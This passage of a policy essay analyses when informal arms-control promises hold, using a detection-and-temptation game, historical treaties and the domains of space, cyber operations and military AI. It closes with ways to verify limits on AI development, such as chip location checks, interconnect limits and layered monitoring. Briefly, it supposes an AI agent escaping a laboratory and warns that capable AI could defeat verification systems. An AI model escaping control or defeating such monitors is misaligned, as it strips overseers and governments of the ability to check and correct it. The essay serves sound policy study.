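| Collapse costs little | 5 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.11 (impossible) |
| Collapse is a disaster | 25 | −17 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

Four conditions therefore favour restraint: cheating gains little, others can see a breach, both states expect to deal with each other for a long time, and both lose a lot if restraint fails. Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. In the last row, the temptation to cheat is very strong, but a modest chance of detection is enough to sustain restraint because both states would lose so much if it collapsed.

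If T is lower than R, the formula gives a negative number, so no detection is needed. For example, a government that does not want to let a computer launch its nuclear missiles will keep a promise not to do so even if nobody can check.

### False alarms and second chances

The game assumes that there are no false alarms and that cooperation ends for good once a state is caught. If innocent conduct instead looks like a breach in one round out of 20, restraint lasts only 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. States then have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, so with T at 5, the required chance of detection rises from 0.11 to 0.21. With T at 20, a false alarm in one round out of 100 is enough to make restraint impossible. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, likewise note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a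 state may be punished even if it complies.

Forgiveness also weakens the incentive to comply. With T at 5, the chance of detection needed to sustain compliance would be 0.27 if the two states returned to restraint after five rounds. But governments do forgive violations. The United States signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with the Soviet Union less than two years after the Soviets broke the informal moratorium on nuclear tests.

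Whether the risk of getting caught deters a violation also depends on how likely the victim is to respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The State Department's fading complaints about Russia's tactical nuclear weapons fit this description. But the reluctance has limits. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and in 2019 it left the treaty.

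### What the historical cases add

Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, reach similar conditions from historical cases. They argue that arms control succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. States weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems, and comply mainly because they fear a rival will respond in kind. In the game, military value raises T and the fear of a response lowers P. Feasibility depends partly on whether states can verify compliance, but also on factors the game leaves out, such as whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can obey it and how many states must take part.

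Poison gas shows why rules need to be clear. The ban in force before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could argue that it had not broken the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Restraint can also fail when armed forces cannot reliably obey, as happened with the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities, but in August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz.

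Accidental violations also become more likely as more states take part. If each state has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a rule by accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accidental violation that year is about 4 per cent with two states and 18 per cent with ten.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on its success. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This supports the case for informal measures, with two qualifications. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep a treaty after an opponent had broken it because of their domestic institutions, so legal form may matter to some governments. The study also concerns conduct in war, when the victim usually notices a violation, whereas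 a hidden weapons programme in peacetime is much harder to notice.

Péczeli names two obstacles to arms control for new technologies: a lack of trust between the major powers and a lack of political will to negotiate restraint. Lack of trust matters less when breaches are obvious and the gains from cheating are small, since neither state has to rely on the other's good faith. It matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, because a suspicious government is more likely to mistake an accident for a breach. According to War on the Rocks, states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

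The lack of political will is more serious. Péczeli thinks a broad arms control proposal is very unlikely to succeed while Russia and China believe they can outcompete the United States. A government that expects to win an arms race does not think the race (P) is much worse than restraint (R), so even perfect detection may not be enough.

The effect of political instability on restraint is less clear. In the game, a leader who expects to lose power soon has less reason to protect future cooperation. But Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. For example, a new leader may want to find out whether an old rival has changed.

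### The Washington Naval Conference

Péczeli looks to the naval conference held in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922 for guidance. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships, which were mainly battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five countries largely stopped building battleships for ten years.

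This treaty shows that states can do without inspectors when breaches are easy to see, though it was binding and so does not show that informal promises work. Coe and Vaynman found that British, American and French officials all thought they could monitor the limits through spies and newspapers. The Admiralty expected that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new battleship. Shipyards built these vessels in the open over several years, so a rival had many chances to notice. If spies had a 40 per cent chance of discovering a ship in any one year, they would have an 87 per cent chance of discovering it within four years. States could not detect small excesses in tonnage, but these mattered little to the balance of power.

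The first of Péczeli's four lessons from the conference is that arms control often records decisions that states have already made. Tight budgets had already restricted shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan. She therefore looks for easy gains where governments have already decided to forgo a capability. The United States has done so with the fractional orbital bombardment system, which would send a nuclear weapon part of the way around the Earth before bringing it down on its target.

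Her second lesson is that a country's capacity to build weapons matters as well as the size of its existing forces. A country that is ahead may still want a limit if its rival could build faster. Today one side leads in chips and the other in nuclear production, so each has something to fear from an unrestricted race.

Third, arms control doesn't have to improve political relations to be useful. Fourth, it can have side effects. After 1922 the competition moved from battleships to cruisers and other smaller ships. The United States and Britain also hoped for further agreements and built fewer ships than they were allowed, which left them less able to deter Japan in the 1930s. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

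### Inspections that reveal too much

The same powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription allowed an army to expand quickly, so spies were not enough to verify limits. France insisted on inspections and Britain refused them. Coe and Vaynman quote British ministers who feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". If France learned how small Britain's stocks were, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

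Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control in general is that an agreement has to be transparent enough to expose cheating, but not so transparent that it helps the rival win a war. If a state's own intelligence is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat, the two sides can reach an agreement without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If it is not, they need inspections, which may be too dangerous to accept.

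Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest example. The United States wanted inspectors to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service, where he could have hidden weapons work. But that service also protected Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to overthrow him, had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show that Iraqi officials worried about this danger. Their obstruction looked to Washington like proof of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

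States can sometimes limit what an inspection reveals by designing it to answer a single question. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The treaty allowed continuous monitoring at a single missile factory in each country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. The measurements did not have to reveal how the permitted missile worked.

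Vaynman and Volpe explain that two features of a technology make verification harder. If its military and civilian uses look alike to outsiders, inspectors have to examine it more closely. If it is used widely across the armed forces and the economy, what inspectors see may expose many other secrets. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, but an inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft, so governments have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections.

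Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone. Of the 24 technologies they examined, five are in this zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 and motor vehicles. Only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the unverified Biological Weapons Convention. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on five cases, and governments made little effort to limit one of them, motor vehicles. For these technologies, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour, since states can observe the effects of an action more easily than they can inspect a capability. But states can then respond only after the damage is done.

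### Promises that ask little

High compliance may be weak evidence that a promise has changed anything. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) challenged scholars who had found that states mostly obey international agreements without much enforcement. These scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, attributed most breaches to unclear rules, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and preferred consultation to punishment.

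Downs and colleagues compare this finding to a school board member's judgement about orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent than in one that has not, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

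They therefore measure an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade treaty, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a 5 per cent reduction in tariffs, but even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a reduction of more than about 37 per cent. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits.

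The promises that need no verification are often those that ask for nothing new, which is a serious problem for informal arms control. It also affects how to interpret the historical research. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier and fuller version of Lamberth and Scharre's argument, counts arms control as successful when it restrains what states do. But a state may refrain from something it never wanted to do.

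To show that a promise had an effect, researchers need evidence of what a government would otherwise have done. One useful sign is that the government gave up something it was already doing or building. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out more than 100 nuclear tests in 1958, some of them in a rush before their informal moratorium began. They carried out none in 1959 or 1960. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters complete, because the naval treaty barred it from finishing the ship.

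How states act just outside a rule's limits, or after it ends, is also evidence of whether the rule constrained them. Navies built many cruisers of 10,000 tons after 1922 because that was the largest size the treaty allowed for ships other than battleships and aircraft carriers. Within a year of the treaty's expiry, Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the permitted size for a battleship. Japanese politics had changed in the meantime, but it is hard to believe the limits had made no difference.

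Researchers can also compare how one government treats different opponents. Italy accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas, then used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, but not against Britain in the Second World War. The ban applied in both wars, but Britain, unlike Ethiopia, could have retaliated with gas. This suggests that fear of retaliation restrained Italy more than the law did, and that Italy did not hold back merely because gas was useless.

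Records of internal debates would be better still. If they showed that Chinese generals had asked to destroy a satellite and that their leaders had refused because they expected criticism, that would be much stronger evidence for a norm than several more years without a test.

A promise can also restrain states that often break it. Drivers who exceed a speed limit by 10 kilometres an hour may still be driving more slowly than they would without one. China's 2015 promise not to engage in commercial cyber theft could have reduced hacking for a year or two, even if China later broke it often.

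For some kinds of breach, technical help and consultation are more useful than punishment, as the scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise argue. If an AI agent escapes from a badly run laboratory, for example, the laboratory's government probably lacked control rather than decided to cheat.

### How the cases score

The table applies the conditions to the main informal measures. It leaves out one condition, the length of the relationship, because most of the states involved will have to deal with one another for decades. The ratings are judgements made after the outcomes were known, so the table illustrates the argument but does not test it.

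| Measure | Gain from cheating | Would others notice? | Loss if restraint fails | Record | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Large | Yes, except for some underground tests | High | Held for almost three years | Strong |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92 | Small at first | Withdrawals partly, destruction rarely | Moderate | Largely kept by the United States, uncertain for Russia | Moderate: faster cuts |
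| Hague Code launch notices, from 2002 | Small | Usually, if they have warning satellites | High in a crisis | Poor in the early years | Some |
| Promise on commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Moderate | Often, after a delay | Moderate | Kept for a time, then broken | Weak |
| UN norm on critical infrastructure, 2015 | Large in a conflict | Damage yes, the attacker less surely | Low for a state already under sanctions | Broken repeatedly | Weak |
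| Moratorium on destructive anti-satellite tests, from 2022 | Small | Yes | Moderate | No test since | Weak so far |
| Human control of nuclear launches, 2024 | Very small | Hardly | Very high | No known breach | None yet |
| US-China AI incident channel, 2026 | Small for accidents, large for attacks | Rarely | High in a crisis | Not known to be open | None yet |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, 2026 | Large in fast combat | Hardly | Unclear | Impossible to judge | None yet |
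| Wassenaar export lists, from 1996 | Moderate: a lost sale | Rarely | Low | Uneven | Mixed |

No measure in the table has lasted where a government could gain a lot by cheating and others would struggle to notice. Most of the measures with better records required little. The main exception is the nuclear test moratorium, which stopped testing that all three governments had been doing often and considered valuable. It lasted almost three years, then collapsed when one of them decided that testing was worth more than the talks. Informal measures can therefore stop activities that governments value, but the restraint may not last.

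The incident channel differs from the other measures because both governments usually want each other to know the truth after a real accident. It therefore needs checks against false messages more than compliance monitoring.

### Space

Of the three domains, space offers the best prospects for non-binding promises, provided they concern conduct. In the game's example, restraint can hold as long as the temptation to break the promise, T, is no more than 3 + 18q, where q is the probability that a violation is noticed. A destructive anti-satellite test is almost certain to be noticed, so q is close to 1 and the promise could hold against a temptation of almost 21. The actual temptation is much smaller because such a strike has little military appeal.

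Banning the weapons themselves is much harder. Vaynman and Volpe trace this difficulty to the 1970s. When governments concluded the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, military and civilian spacecraft were few and fairly easy to tell apart, so American officials were content to rely on their own intelligence. A decade later, spacecraft could manoeuvre close to satellites and dock with them. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack satellites. The United States refused because it considered the Shuttle civilian, but it had no good way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would reveal too much about American space systems.

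Keep-out zones fall between these two cases. Breaches would be easy to detect, but accidental ones would cause false alarms, so the rule would need a procedure for explaining an approach before anyone treated it as a breach. The rule would be weakest just before a war, when an attacker would gain the most from destroying a warning satellite and neither government expected much future cooperation.

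The moratorium on tests would be more impressive if China, India or Russia joined it and then gave up a test that its armed forces wanted. So far, states seem able to keep the promise without verification, but it has probably changed little.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the least promising domain for unverified restraint. An attacker faces consequences only if the victim detects the attack, identifies the attacker and responds. If the chances of these steps are 90, 50 and 30 per cent, the attacker faces consequences only 13.5 per cent of the time. In the example, restraint would then hold only up to a temptation of about 5.4, barely more than the smallest in the first table.

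Governments can improve the last two figures. If they could identify the attacker 80 per cent of the time and responded in 80 per cent of those cases, the combined chance would rise to 58 per cent, and restraint could hold against a temptation of more than 13. Faster joint accusations and penalties agreed in advance would therefore help cyber norms more than additional declarations. Such accusations and penalties would do little about spying or hidden access to power grids, which victims may not discover for years.

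Promises are most likely to last when they protect targets that an attacker gains little by hitting, such as the emergency teams that repair computer networks. Even these promises need a clear list or symbol to identify who is protected, because an attacker cannot avoid a team it doesn't recognise.

Péczeli's proposed promise not to enter nuclear command systems is harder to judge. A nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries, which should encourage restraint. But that danger deters an intruder only if it thinks getting caught could lead to war, and a confident intruder may not expect to be caught. Information from these systems is also most valuable in a crisis. The promise might still discourage reckless operations in peacetime, but states would be unwise to rely on it instead of protecting their own systems.

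### Military AI

AI covers activities too varied for a single verdict. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches can last without verification, but it is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. It would be deeper if a government had to give up something useful to keep it, for example by slowing a warning system to give officers time to check the result.

Promises about human control in ordinary combat are much less likely to work. An army may win battles by letting its weapons act faster than a person can approve each target, and outsiders cannot see the settings in its software.

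Because an army could change its software after an inspection, Lamberth and Scharre suggest continuous monitoring, with devices that would alert inspectors to any change. But they warn that an innocent software update on the eve of a conflict could set off a false alarm, leading a rival to think the army was breaking the agreement.

They also suggest restricting features that outsiders can observe. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones that hunt people could ban all armed drones below a certain size, however they are controlled. This would be easier to monitor than a ban on autonomy, but it would also prohibit drones that soldiers steer by hand. Armies now find these so useful that states would gain a lot by cheating. States might more easily accept an autonomous incidents agreement, which would restrict only what drones do near a rival's forces.

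### Verifying AI agreements through chips and data centres

The prospects for non-binding limits could change most for the development of very large AI models. At present, a government could promise to limit this development and secretly continue it. But training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips, and several researchers have studied how states could monitor those chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them, which would be easier for inspectors than searching for secret data centres. Such data centres are hard to find because a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to train a very large model within a year, needs roughly 14 megawatts of electricity, no more than some factories use.

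*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the ways to verify and enforce AI agreements. One method under discussion checks a chip's location by timing its answer to a coded message. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that should be in Ireland could not pass this test from Shanghai unless someone had extracted its secret code and put it in another device.

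A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses limits on the connections between groups of chips. Training a large model normally requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a smaller group can often run a finished model by itself. Slow connections between groups would therefore make large training runs much harder but still allow ordinary use. The restriction would weaken if developers learned to train models across poorly connected sites or to build equally capable models with fewer chips.

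No single verification method has to be perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI. If each of six independent layers had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a breach, together they would have an 88 per cent chance. The combined chance would be much lower if one trick could defeat several layers. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 10 to 88 per cent would raise the temptation that restraint could withstand from less than 5 to almost 19.

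Such a system would run into the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI, where access that proves compliance could also expose vulnerabilities. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models alongside military work. As with the neutron detector, the solution may be a device that reveals only one fact, such as whether a group of chips was used in a training run above the agreed size. Both governments would need to trust that the device did nothing else.

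Some monitoring needs no cooperation. Satellites can photograph large data centres, and the United States could require location checks on the chips it exports. Péczeli notes that AI already helps analysts identify objects in satellite images. Better tools of this kind could make informal promises more credible without inspectors. But American export rules would not add such checks to chips that China makes for itself, and China has no similar control over American chips. A balanced system would probably require a negotiated agreement, which, like the Vienna Document, would not have to be a treaty.

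Even certain detection would not be enough if the first country to develop a much stronger AI could permanently dominate the others. According to War on the Rocks, a race for such a monopoly may offer no basis for restraint. This resembles T = 25 in the game. The winner would also have little reason to fear the collapse of cooperation.

Early detection could change this. In the simple game, a cheater enjoys its full gain before anyone reacts. Coe and Vaynman instead assume that perfect monitoring would reveal cheating at once, so the rival could respond just as it would have done without an agreement. They find that a deal is then possible however great the temptation, provided monitoring reveals no other secrets. Suppose inspectors in the simple game could catch a cheater halfway through the round, when it had made only half its gain. With T at 25, the chance of detection needed would fall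 from an impossible 1.22 to about 0.76. Inspectors would therefore be far more useful if they discovered a forbidden training run in its second month than if they proved it after the model was finished.

The response to cheating also has to be credible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* mentions the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal, under which states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. This threat would reduce the gain from cheating, but a false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another's data centres. Halting chip sales or expanding research to match the rival's would be slower but much less dangerous.

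If these methods work, large-scale AI development could become like battleship construction, where cheating takes months and leaves physical evidence. They would not help much with a small targeting program. They could also become less reliable as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that verification systems that highly capable AI cannot defeat may be very difficult to build. Governments that want such systems therefore have reason to test them before the models they would monitor become much stronger.
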